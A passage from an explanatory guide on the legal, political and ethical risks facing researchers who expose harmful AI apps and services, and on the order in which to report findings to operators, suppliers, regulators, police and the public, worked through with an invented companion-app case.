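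In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, called the research socially important but recommended refusing the exemption. She concluded that researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms through accounts, usage limits and contract terms, which a copyright exemption could not remove. The Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

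The refusal does less damage than it might have because the Register also found that the testing was probably not infringing and was unlikely to fall under section 1201. A researcher could cite that finding if an operator threatened to sue over a cleverly worded prompt. But a court could disagree, and the finding concerned models that run on a company's own servers, so it offers little guidance on breaking the copy protection on a downloaded app. Researchers with evidence that section 1201 is stopping their work can apply again in the next round, due in 2027.

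### Defamation and data protection

An operator can sue for defamation over a false statement that damages its reputation. In the United States, a company that sues over a matter of public concern generally has to prove that the statement was false. In England, the researcher has to prove that it was true, or that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. A researcher with recordings can easily defend a sentence such as "on 3 March the app returned a nude image in each of five tests", but would find "the owner is a criminal" much harder to defend, even if it turned out to be true.

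Many companies sue knowing they may lose, because the defendant has to pay lawyers for years either way. Lawyers call this a strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP. California lets a defendant ask the court to strike out such a claim early. The company must then show it has a realistic chance of winning, and if it can't, it pays the defendant's legal costs. More than 30 US states have similar laws of varying strength, but there is no federal one. An EU directive, which member states had to put into their own law by May 2026, lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early in civil cases with a cross-border element.

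Data protection law poses a different kind of risk because the researcher may really be harming people. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, collecting photographs of identifiable people counts as processing their data, even if the photographs were already exposed online. The researcher needs a lawful basis and must keep the material secure and use no more of it than necessary. Exemptions exist for journalism and academic research, but their scope differs between member states. The classmate would have good reason to complain about a researcher who kept a private copy of the whole folder.

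Companies can also invoke privacy to stop research that embarrasses them. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising and disinformation on its service, citing its privacy obligations under an FTC order. An FTC official replied that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The dispute led researchers to found the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in 2022.

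### Whether broad protection would shelter intruders

Companies worry that if the law protected researchers more broadly, people who broke into their systems would call it research. Opponents of the copyright exemption raised a similar concern. ACT, a trade association for app makers, argued that the proposal set no limits on the research and could damage "all software markets". The bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared that the exemption would cover any disc player with AI in it.

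Careful drafting can address much of this concern. Before analysing the proposal, the Register narrowed it to good-faith research on parts of generative AI systems that companies provide as online services, a version that would have excluded a disc player.

Protection can also depend on conduct, which leaves more evidence than motive does. An investigator can check how many records someone copied, whether they damaged anything, whom they told and whether they asked for money. The Justice Department's policy excludes anyone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner. The Storm-2139 group, which used stolen keys to resell access to Microsoft's image service, would fail every version of this test.

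Most tests of harmful AI behaviour involve no intrusion. A researcher who signs up for an app, uploads a picture of an invented person and records the result has not entered anyone else's account or files. Lawmakers could fully protect this kind of test without loosening the rules on entering private systems.

The hard cases are intrusions that do some good. A source gave TechCrunch the database that let victims of TheTruthSpy check their phones. If that person broke in to get it, neither the Portuguese law nor HackerOne's safe harbour would have protected them. A law that did would also protect people who broke into companies they wrongly considered harmful. It is more reasonable to leave such cases to prosecutors' judgement and to protect the people who later receive the data. In the United States, journalists can generally publish truthful information of public concern that a source obtained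 illegally, provided they had no part in the crime. The Supreme Court established this in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* in 2001.

### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The CCDH had already spent years in court with X when it estimated how many sexual images Grok had made. Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* recounts that X sued the group in July 2023 over its reports on hate speech and disinformation, and accused it of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. X claimed that the group had broken the terms of service by scraping posts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*. X did not sue for defamation, which would have put the accuracy of the reports at issue.

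A federal judge in California dismissed X's lawsuit in March 2024, partly under the state's law against abusive lawsuits, and wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. At a hearing in autumn 2026, one Ninth Circuit judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The appeal seems to be undecided as of 5 December 2026, more than three years after X sued.

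State laws against abusive lawsuits offer little help if a company sues in another country. X has also sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, in Ireland and Singapore. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that an appeals court lifted an order against those foreign cases because the group had waited too long to seek it. Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars fighting X. Few independent researchers could afford that, so before publishing they should find out whether a university, newsroom or insurer would pay for their defence.

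### Visa bans and political pressure

Governments can also punish researchers. In May 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced visa restrictions on foreign officials whom the government holds responsible for censoring Americans. An internal memorandum extended the restrictions to anyone "complicit in" such censorship and to their immediate family. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) traces how the policy expanded. In December 2025 the State Department told consular officers to check applicants' work histories for fact-checking, content moderation, and trust and safety work, and to try to refuse the visa if they found any.

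On 23 December Rubio barred five people from the country: the CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse; and Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. Only Breton had held public office. The Commission had fined X less than three weeks earlier, and Rubio had called the fine an attack on the American people.

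Ahmed was a permanent resident of the United States, and Rubio had declared him deportable without warning. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025) reports his argument that the government was retaliating for his speech. He won a temporary order against his detention on 25 December. The CCDH published its estimate of Grok's sexual images the following month, so that work can't have been the reason for Rubio's decision.

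The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued over the policy in March 2026. Some of its foreign members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public, and the coalition had suspended its in-person events in the United States. On 14 July Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably violates the First Amendment by targeting one side of the debate over content moderation. He accepted that the government may have a legitimate interest in excluding foreign officials who censor Americans, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*.

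The court confirmed on 4 November that the suspension covers a disputed paragraph, according to filings listed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. That helps foreign researchers for now, but it isn't a final judgment. A foreign researcher who reports an American company to a European regulator should consider the effect on future travel, and may prefer that a colleague sign the complaint.

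American citizens have come under political pressure too. In 2023, a House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory on the theory that its disinformation research amounted to censorship. After that inquiry and related lawsuits, the Observatory lost its funding and leadership and wound down, according to the U.S. District Court's opinion. Stanford denied at the time that it was closing the group because of outside pressure. The Observatory had also found suspected child abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset, so pressure over one kind of research can end other work that few people object to.

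### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse

In May 2026 a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published several unpatched Windows flaws and working attack code. In Simpson's account of the dispute that followed, the researcher said they had reported the flaws to Microsoft first, and that the company had deleted the account they used for reporting. Microsoft said the publication had bypassed proper coordination. It accused the researcher of enabling crime, mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and pointed to possible police action.

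Other researchers objected, and Microsoft later said it had no intention of pursuing people for conducting or publishing security research. It kept the option of working with the police when someone breaks the law and harms customers. That position is reasonable, but Microsoft stated it only after the threat had alarmed people. Publishing attack code for unpatched software can also hurt many customers, so the company had reason to criticize it, but not to talk about crime.

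Simpson cites a survey by a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, in which 60% of researchers gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. The survey is about ten years old and asked about intentions, so it can't show how many reports such threats prevent. But it does suggest that a company that threatens one researcher will hear less from others. That is a drawback for a company that wants the reports, but a complicit operator benefits from it.

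### Insiders

Employees and contractors can often see what outside researchers have to infer, such as the complaints a company received or the code that hides a feature. They usually have permission to use the systems that hold this evidence, so they face less risk of a hacking charge than outsiders. But they owe confidentiality to their employer, who can dismiss them. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company.

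California's frontier AI law and the EU's whistleblower directive protect some insiders. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect more, but insiders can rely on it only if it has since become law.

| | California's frontier AI law | EU whistleblower directive | US bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, volunteers, applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
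| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | Breaches of listed areas of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Breaches of federal law involving AI, some security lapses, and failures to deal with serious dangers |
| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company | The company or a public authority; the public in some circumstances | Regulators, the police, Congress, or a manager |

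The California law is narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A warning that a chatbot was undressing people in photographs would not meet that test, but the engineer who gave it might be protected by California's older, broader law for employees who report illegal conduct. The EU directive is more useful here because the AI Act now bans nudification tools. A contractor who worked on such an app could report it to a national authority and be protected against retaliation.

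The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who gives a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law, but not someone who posts the same document online. Copying only the relevant records is safer than taking everything within reach, both for insiders and for outsiders who find an open folder.

Many employers tell staff to raise concerns internally first, much as vendors ask researchers to report to them first. Simpson cautions that disclosing vulnerabilities isn't whistleblowing, but says both depend on people trusting the channel. Both also depend on the company being able and willing to fix the problem, and on it treating the person who reports it fairly. If a safety engineer finds that a filter has stopped working, a manager may be able to restore it that afternoon. But if the manager ordered the filter's removal,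 an engineer who reports it internally risks revealing their objection to the person responsible.

The EU whistleblower directive encourages internal reporting where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the worker sees no risk of retaliation, but workers may go straight to a public authority. They can also go public and keep their protection if an authority has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. Three months is close to the 90 days that many researchers give a vendor. Workers needn't wait if the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to an authority would probably achieve little, for example because somebody may destroy the evidence.

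Companies with fewer than 50 workers generally don't need an internal reporting channel under the directive, and the firm behind a nudification app may well be that small. Its managers also know what the app does, so an employee has little reason to report to them. An employee who wrote part of the harmful code should see a criminal lawyer before approaching an authority, because protection from retaliation does not excuse a crime already committed.

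## In what order to use the routes

A researcher who finds a harmful service can tell its operator, its suppliers, a regulator, the police or the public, and will often need to tell several of them. The order matters because each report changes what the next one can achieve.

### How one route can spoil another

A host that shuts down a service may also delete records that the police need. Spyhide, a stalkerware app, continued under the name Oospy after it was hacked. According to SC Media's *Oospy spyware ceases operations*, it ended only when its web host, Hetzner, shut down the server that held data from thousands of Android phones. Hetzner was right to shut down that server, because the app couldn't run without it, but investigators would also have wanted a copy. A researcher should therefore ask a host to disconnect a server and keep its contents.

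Contacting an operator can alert it even if it never replies. Catwatchful's administrator opened TechCrunch's emails but did not answer them, according to an extract of TechCrunch's report posted on Slashdot.

Publication ends a confidential inquiry, much as Bitdefender's announcement ended the quiet rescue of DarkSide's victims. Secrets also get out by accident. According to CERT/CC's *How to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures*, leaks become more likely with more parties and longer embargoes. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the secret in any week, independently of the others. The chance of a leak within six weeks is then about 17% with three recipients and about 45% with ten.

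Waiting for someone else to act leaves people exposed. Google heard about Catwatchful on 23 June 2025 and took a month to suspend its account (Whittaker, 2025, *Google allegedly shuts down Catwatchful spyware one month after TechCrunch report*). Meanwhile, strangers may also find a leak. Two hacking groups independently found the flaw that TheTruthSpy's operators had never fixed (Rigby, *Hackers Uncover New TheTruthSpy Stalkerware Victims*).

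Even closing a company can put its users at risk. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, is in bankruptcy. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that one $10 million bid covers both the app and the records of its users' conversations. Bell (2026) reports in *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* that state attorneys general are trying to stop the sale, which would include explicit conversations with children. A researcher whose report might close a company should ask a regulator to have such records deleted once investigators have what they need.

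### The routes compared

| Route | Speed | Evidence needed | Power to stop the harm | If the researcher is wrong | Usual way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Hours, if it wants to act: GenNomis closed its leak at once | A fault it can confirm: Lee told ICEBlock's developer which version his server was running | Complete: Meta and Yandex stopped their tracking in a day | Little is lost: SocialBook could have replied that MagicEdit wasn't its app | Silence: Whittaker heard nothing from TheTruthSpy's developer in 2021 |
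| Supplier | Hours to weeks: a host cut off Catwatchful the same day, but Google took a month | Exact addresses and a broken rule: Google said it couldn't investigate deepfake sites without their domains | Partial: Kiwi Farms lost half its activity, then recovered | It can restore service: FoloToy's bear offered OpenAI models again within weeks | Displacement: Catwatchful was back the next day |
| Regulator | Months or years: Volkswagen's cheating became public 16 months after the engineers' report | Proof that fits a legal rule: Vergnolle checked X's risk reports against the DSA | Strong where its orders apply: the FTC banned SpyFone and made it delete its data | It can drop the point: Ofcom set aside part of its X case without a finding | Delay: no published finding on Grok's images by day 341 |
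| Police | Months or years: OnlyFake took 28 months from exposé to sentence | Proof of a crime: FBI agents bought fake documents from OnlyFake | Arrests and seizures: French police arrested a suspect and US authorities seized CFAKE.com | Hard to undo: a judge had sentenced Auernheimer before his appeal succeeded | The law misses the operator: Strahler's conviction shut down none of the tools he used |
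| Publication | Days or weeks: Sony BMG stopped making its discs after 11 days | Findings that others can check: browser makers reproduced Meta's tracking | Indirect: a news story led San Francisco to sue the operators of 16 nudification sites | Nobody can take it back: Askar published without knowing that Mojang had tried to fix Minecraft | Free advertising: visitors crashed DeepNude's website |

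Regulators and the police are slow, so a researcher should usually contact them early. Publication should usually come last, because it is the hardest step to undo. Operators and suppliers can act within hours, so when to approach them depends on who is being hurt and what evidence might be destroyed after a warning.

### A companion app, day by day

This example and its dates are invented. A small American company sells an AI companion app, in which users chat with made-up characters. It rents its servers, uses an outside provider's model through an API, and offers the app in both main app stores. A researcher opens ten accounts and says in the first message of each that the user is 12. In eight of the conversations, the character turns the chat sexual without prompting, and the app then asks for money to continue. The researcher also finds that anyone with the right web address can read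 the app's chat logs.

Other people have run similar tests. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reports that a toy marketed for toddlers gave sexual replies to an adult who spoke to it as a young child. In the Character.AI case, Brinsa describes a character that told a researcher posing as a 12-year-old, "no one can see us."

The operator is probably complicit in the sexual conversations, since it charges for them, but it may only be careless about the leak. The researcher saves the app, its store pages, advertisements and terms, and recordings of the ten conversations, with a hash of each file. The advertisements may help prove intent. When the founder of the stalkerware company pcTattletale pleaded guilty to hacking and conspiracy, investigators pointed to how he had marketed the software, according to Security Boulevard.

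To document the leak, the researcher writes down the address, the time, the number of records and the names of the data fields. They don't copy any logs, because the logs may contain sexual pictures that children sent of themselves. They stop each test as soon as the conversation has clearly turned sexual, and never ask for images. Some countries, including Canada and Australia, ban even written sexual material about children, so the researcher should see a lawyer before testing.

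| Date | Recipient | What the researcher tells them and asks for | What the researcher withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, Tuesday 2 March 2027, morning | The CyberTipline and the police | The leak's address, the test results and a list of suppliers; asks them to have the records preserved | No facts, but attaches no logs |
| Day 1, morning | The state attorney general | A one-page summary of the tests; suggests that staff record the app before Thursday | The leak's address |
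| Day 1, evening | The operator | The leak's address; asks it to make the logs private by noon on Thursday | The tests and the other reports |
| Day 3, Thursday 4 March | App stores, model provider and payment firm | The recordings, with exact prompts and answers; asks them to suspend the app and keep its account records | The leak and the police report |
| Day 3, if the leak is still open | The host | The leak's address; asks it to block public access without deleting anything | The tests and the police report |
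| Day 14, Monday 15 March | The host | The tests; asks it to disconnect the whole service and keep the disks | The police report |
| Day 14 | The attorney general and a European data protection authority | A full complaint, including what each supplier did | Children's names and messages |
| Day 45, Thursday 15 April | The public | The app's name, what it did, when the logs were open, and advice for parents | The prompts, the children's words and the logs' address |

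The police hear about the leak a few hours before the operator does, which may not give them enough time to preserve anything. The researcher accepts that risk because a stranger who found the logs could blackmail the children. In the email to the operator, the researcher asks it to make the logs private and doesn't mention deleting them.

At noon on Thursday, the researcher reports the sexual conversations to the app stores, model provider and payment firm, whether or not the leak has closed. The stores can stop new downloads. The provider can interrupt conversations on phones that already have the app, until the operator switches models. The payment firm can cut the income that makes the harm worthwhile to the operator, as in the earlier payoff example. If 30 more children a day start such conversations, telling the stores on day 14 instead of day 3 could expose another 330 children. The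 researcher delays these reports only if an investigator asks for a short wait with a fixed end, such as until Monday to copy the servers.

The researcher waits longer to tell the host about the tests because the host's servers hold the best evidence. The researcher asks the host to disconnect the servers on day 14, or on the day the police confirm they have copied them, if that is earlier. The researcher also checks daily whether the app has returned under another name and, if it has, sends each new supplier the evidence that links the two versions.

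The full complaint also goes to a data protection authority because the app has users in Italy. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that Italy fined the companion app Replika €5 million, partly over its age checks. A British researcher would have a less obvious place to send the complaint, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover every private chatbot and Ofcom was still gathering evidence on companions for its *Artificial Intimacy* (2026).

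The month after day 14 gives the attorney general time to demand documents while the app is unavailable to new users. If the stores refuse to remove it, the researcher should publish on day 14, because otherwise more children would download it while their parents knew nothing. If the leak is still open at publication, the article can warn that the logs are exposed without explaining how to reach them. In the planned order, the operator gets a request for comment on Tuesday 13 April, two days before the article is published. Publication may also help families act for themselves because, according to Mills, California's companion chatbot law lets people sue without waiting for a regulator.

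### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the operator replies within an hour, closes the leak and asks whether the researcher has found anything else. Closing a leak protects the operator's business, so this is weak evidence of good intentions. But the researcher has already saved the recordings, so there is little to lose by mentioning the sexual conversations on day 2. If the operator turns off sexual content that day for everyone whose age it hasn't checked, the reports to suppliers can wait. The researcher should repeat the tests from new accounts on days 3 and 14, and return to the original order if the behaviour comes back. The researcher should still report to the police and the attorney general, because the repair doesn't resolve what happened to children before it.

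If the host is complicit too, reporting to it amounts to reporting to the operator, so the researcher should instead report to a company the host depends on, such as the data centre that houses its machines. The researcher should tell the police about the host's complicity on day 1, because the police can't rely on the host to preserve evidence. The model provider's logs also become more useful, since they may hold the same conversations on servers the operator can't reach. The researcher should still tell the operator about the leak, since exposure could frighten off the operator's customers.

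The order changes when the operator is a leading AI company. Such a company has staff who can confirm both findings, and it may not know about the conversations. Brinsa mentions a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. A failure of that kind is more likely to be accidental than deliberate. The researcher would report everything to the company on day 1 and tell the regulator at the same time, then allow two days for the leak and perhaps a week for the conversations. Most suppliers matter less, because the company may own both the model and the servers. If nothing changes, the researcher can publish earlier, on day 14, because a well-known company may respond to public pressure as quickly as X did over Grok.

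The researcher may also be mistaken. If only one of ten test conversations turned sexual, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, at 95% confidence. If eight did, the range is about 44% to 97%. The researcher should run more tests, ask a colleague to repeat them, and check whether the character responds differently to a user who says she is 25. The researcher can report the uncertain result early to the operator and the attorney general, because both can investigate it without shutting anything down. Publication and requests to suspend the app should wait for the new tests. This caution isn't necessary for the leak, because the researcher has seen it directly.

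### Testing the order against research ethics

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapts the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to ethics in medical and behavioural research, for people who study computer systems. It has four principles:

- **Respect for persons:** treat people as able to decide for themselves, and protect those who can't, including people affected by research who aren't its subjects.
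- **Beneficence:** do not harm, and weigh the probable benefits and harms systematically.
- **Justice:** share the benefits and burdens fairly.
- **Respect for law and public interest:** check which laws apply, be open about methods, and accept responsibility for the results.

Going to suppliers fits the second principle well. When researchers can't notify everyone at risk, Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues suggest notifying service providers or others with the authority and ability to reduce the harm. They add that a plan should allow for recipients who can't or won't act, which is why the companion app's schedule has a fallback at each step.

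The third principle concerns who is harmed by publication. Attackers may use a published flaw before anyone can repair it, and here the harm would fall on the children in the logs. That supports withholding the address even if the operator never closes the leak. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues also say that researchers should not judge guilt or innocence. The logs may show adults seeking out sexual talk with childlike characters, and the researcher should leave those people to the police.

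*The Menlo Report* deals mainly with harm that research itself may cause. It is less helpful when a company causes the harm and the researcher has to choose how long to let it continue. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) examines harder choices by comparing two kinds of moral reasoning. A consequentialist picks the action with the best overall results. A deontologist considers people's rights and their duties to one another, and in the strict Kantian version the paper uses, good results can't excuse violating a right.

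One of their scenarios supports publishing before contacting a hostile company. The company doesn't care about security and will go to court to block publication if researchers contact it first. It will start work on a patch only after the public learns of the flaw, and the patch will take six months. Attackers need three months to use a published flaw and will find it on their own after a year.

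| First step | Attacks begin | Patch arrives | Users exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 months |
| Tell the company | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |

Judged by consequences, the researchers should publish. A deontologist could object that they would knowingly expose users to danger during the first three months, or could argue that users have a right to know about the danger. The figures also assume that the researchers are certain how the company will behave. Most researchers are closer to a version of the case in which they know only that companies in the industry tend to sue and neglect security. Under the companion app's schedule, the researchers tell the operator only about the leak until two days before publication, which reduces the risk of a court order.

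A consequentialist and a deontologist could disagree about day 3. Suppose that leaving the app alone until day 14 would raise the chance of catching its owner from 10% to 40%, and that catching the owner would prevent a later app from reaching 3,000 children. The delay would spare 900 children on average but expose 330. A consequentialist who trusted those figures would wait. A deontologist would refuse to leave today's children in harm's way as a means of protecting others. The schedule follows the deontologist's answer, partly because a researcher can observe the present harm but can only guess at the chance of catching the owner.

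Reading the exposed logs raises a similar conflict. The logs could show how many children the app has steered into sexual talk, which would strengthen the complaint. Kohno and colleagues consider a scenario in which stolen job applications could reveal bias in a hiring system, but the applicants have asked everyone to delete them. A consequentialist would favour studying the data because many future applicants would benefit, but doing so would violate the applicants' privacy. The case for leaving the children's logs alone is stronger, because the researcher's own tests already show the behaviour and the police can lawfully count the victims.

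The two approaches also differ on whether to tell each child that strangers could have read their messages. In another scenario, researchers find an unfixable flaw in a medical implant and assume that nobody will ever exploit it. A consequentialist doesn't tell patients, because the news could frighten some into giving up a device that extends their lives. A deontologist tells them, because they have a right to make an informed choice. If the companion app's server records showed that no stranger had opened the logs, telling each family might only cause distress, and could reveal a teenager's sexuality to a hostile parent. But the children would still have a right to know. The public article is a compromise, because it lets users learn about the leak without revealing to anyone else in their household that they used the app.

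A promise of secrecy can later conflict with the need to warn people. Kohno and colleagues imagine someone who reviews a confidential research paper and finds that it describes a serious flaw in their own employer's product. Warning the employer would have better consequences, but it would break the reviewer's promise. The researcher could face the same choice if they promised the attorney general silence until the inquiry ended and the app came back before then. They should promise silence only until a stated date, with an exception if children are in danger again.

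Kohno and colleagues propose a method called ethics modelling for finding such conflicts early. The researcher lists everyone a decision could affect and what each could lose or gain. For each option, the researcher then lists the benefits, the harms, and the rights it would respect or violate, both with and without an attacker. For the companion app, the list of people should include children who use it, children whose messages are already in the logs, their parents, adult customers, the operator's staff and the researcher. Doing this before day 1 also makes it harder for the researcher to choose the option that best suits their career and justify it morally afterwards.
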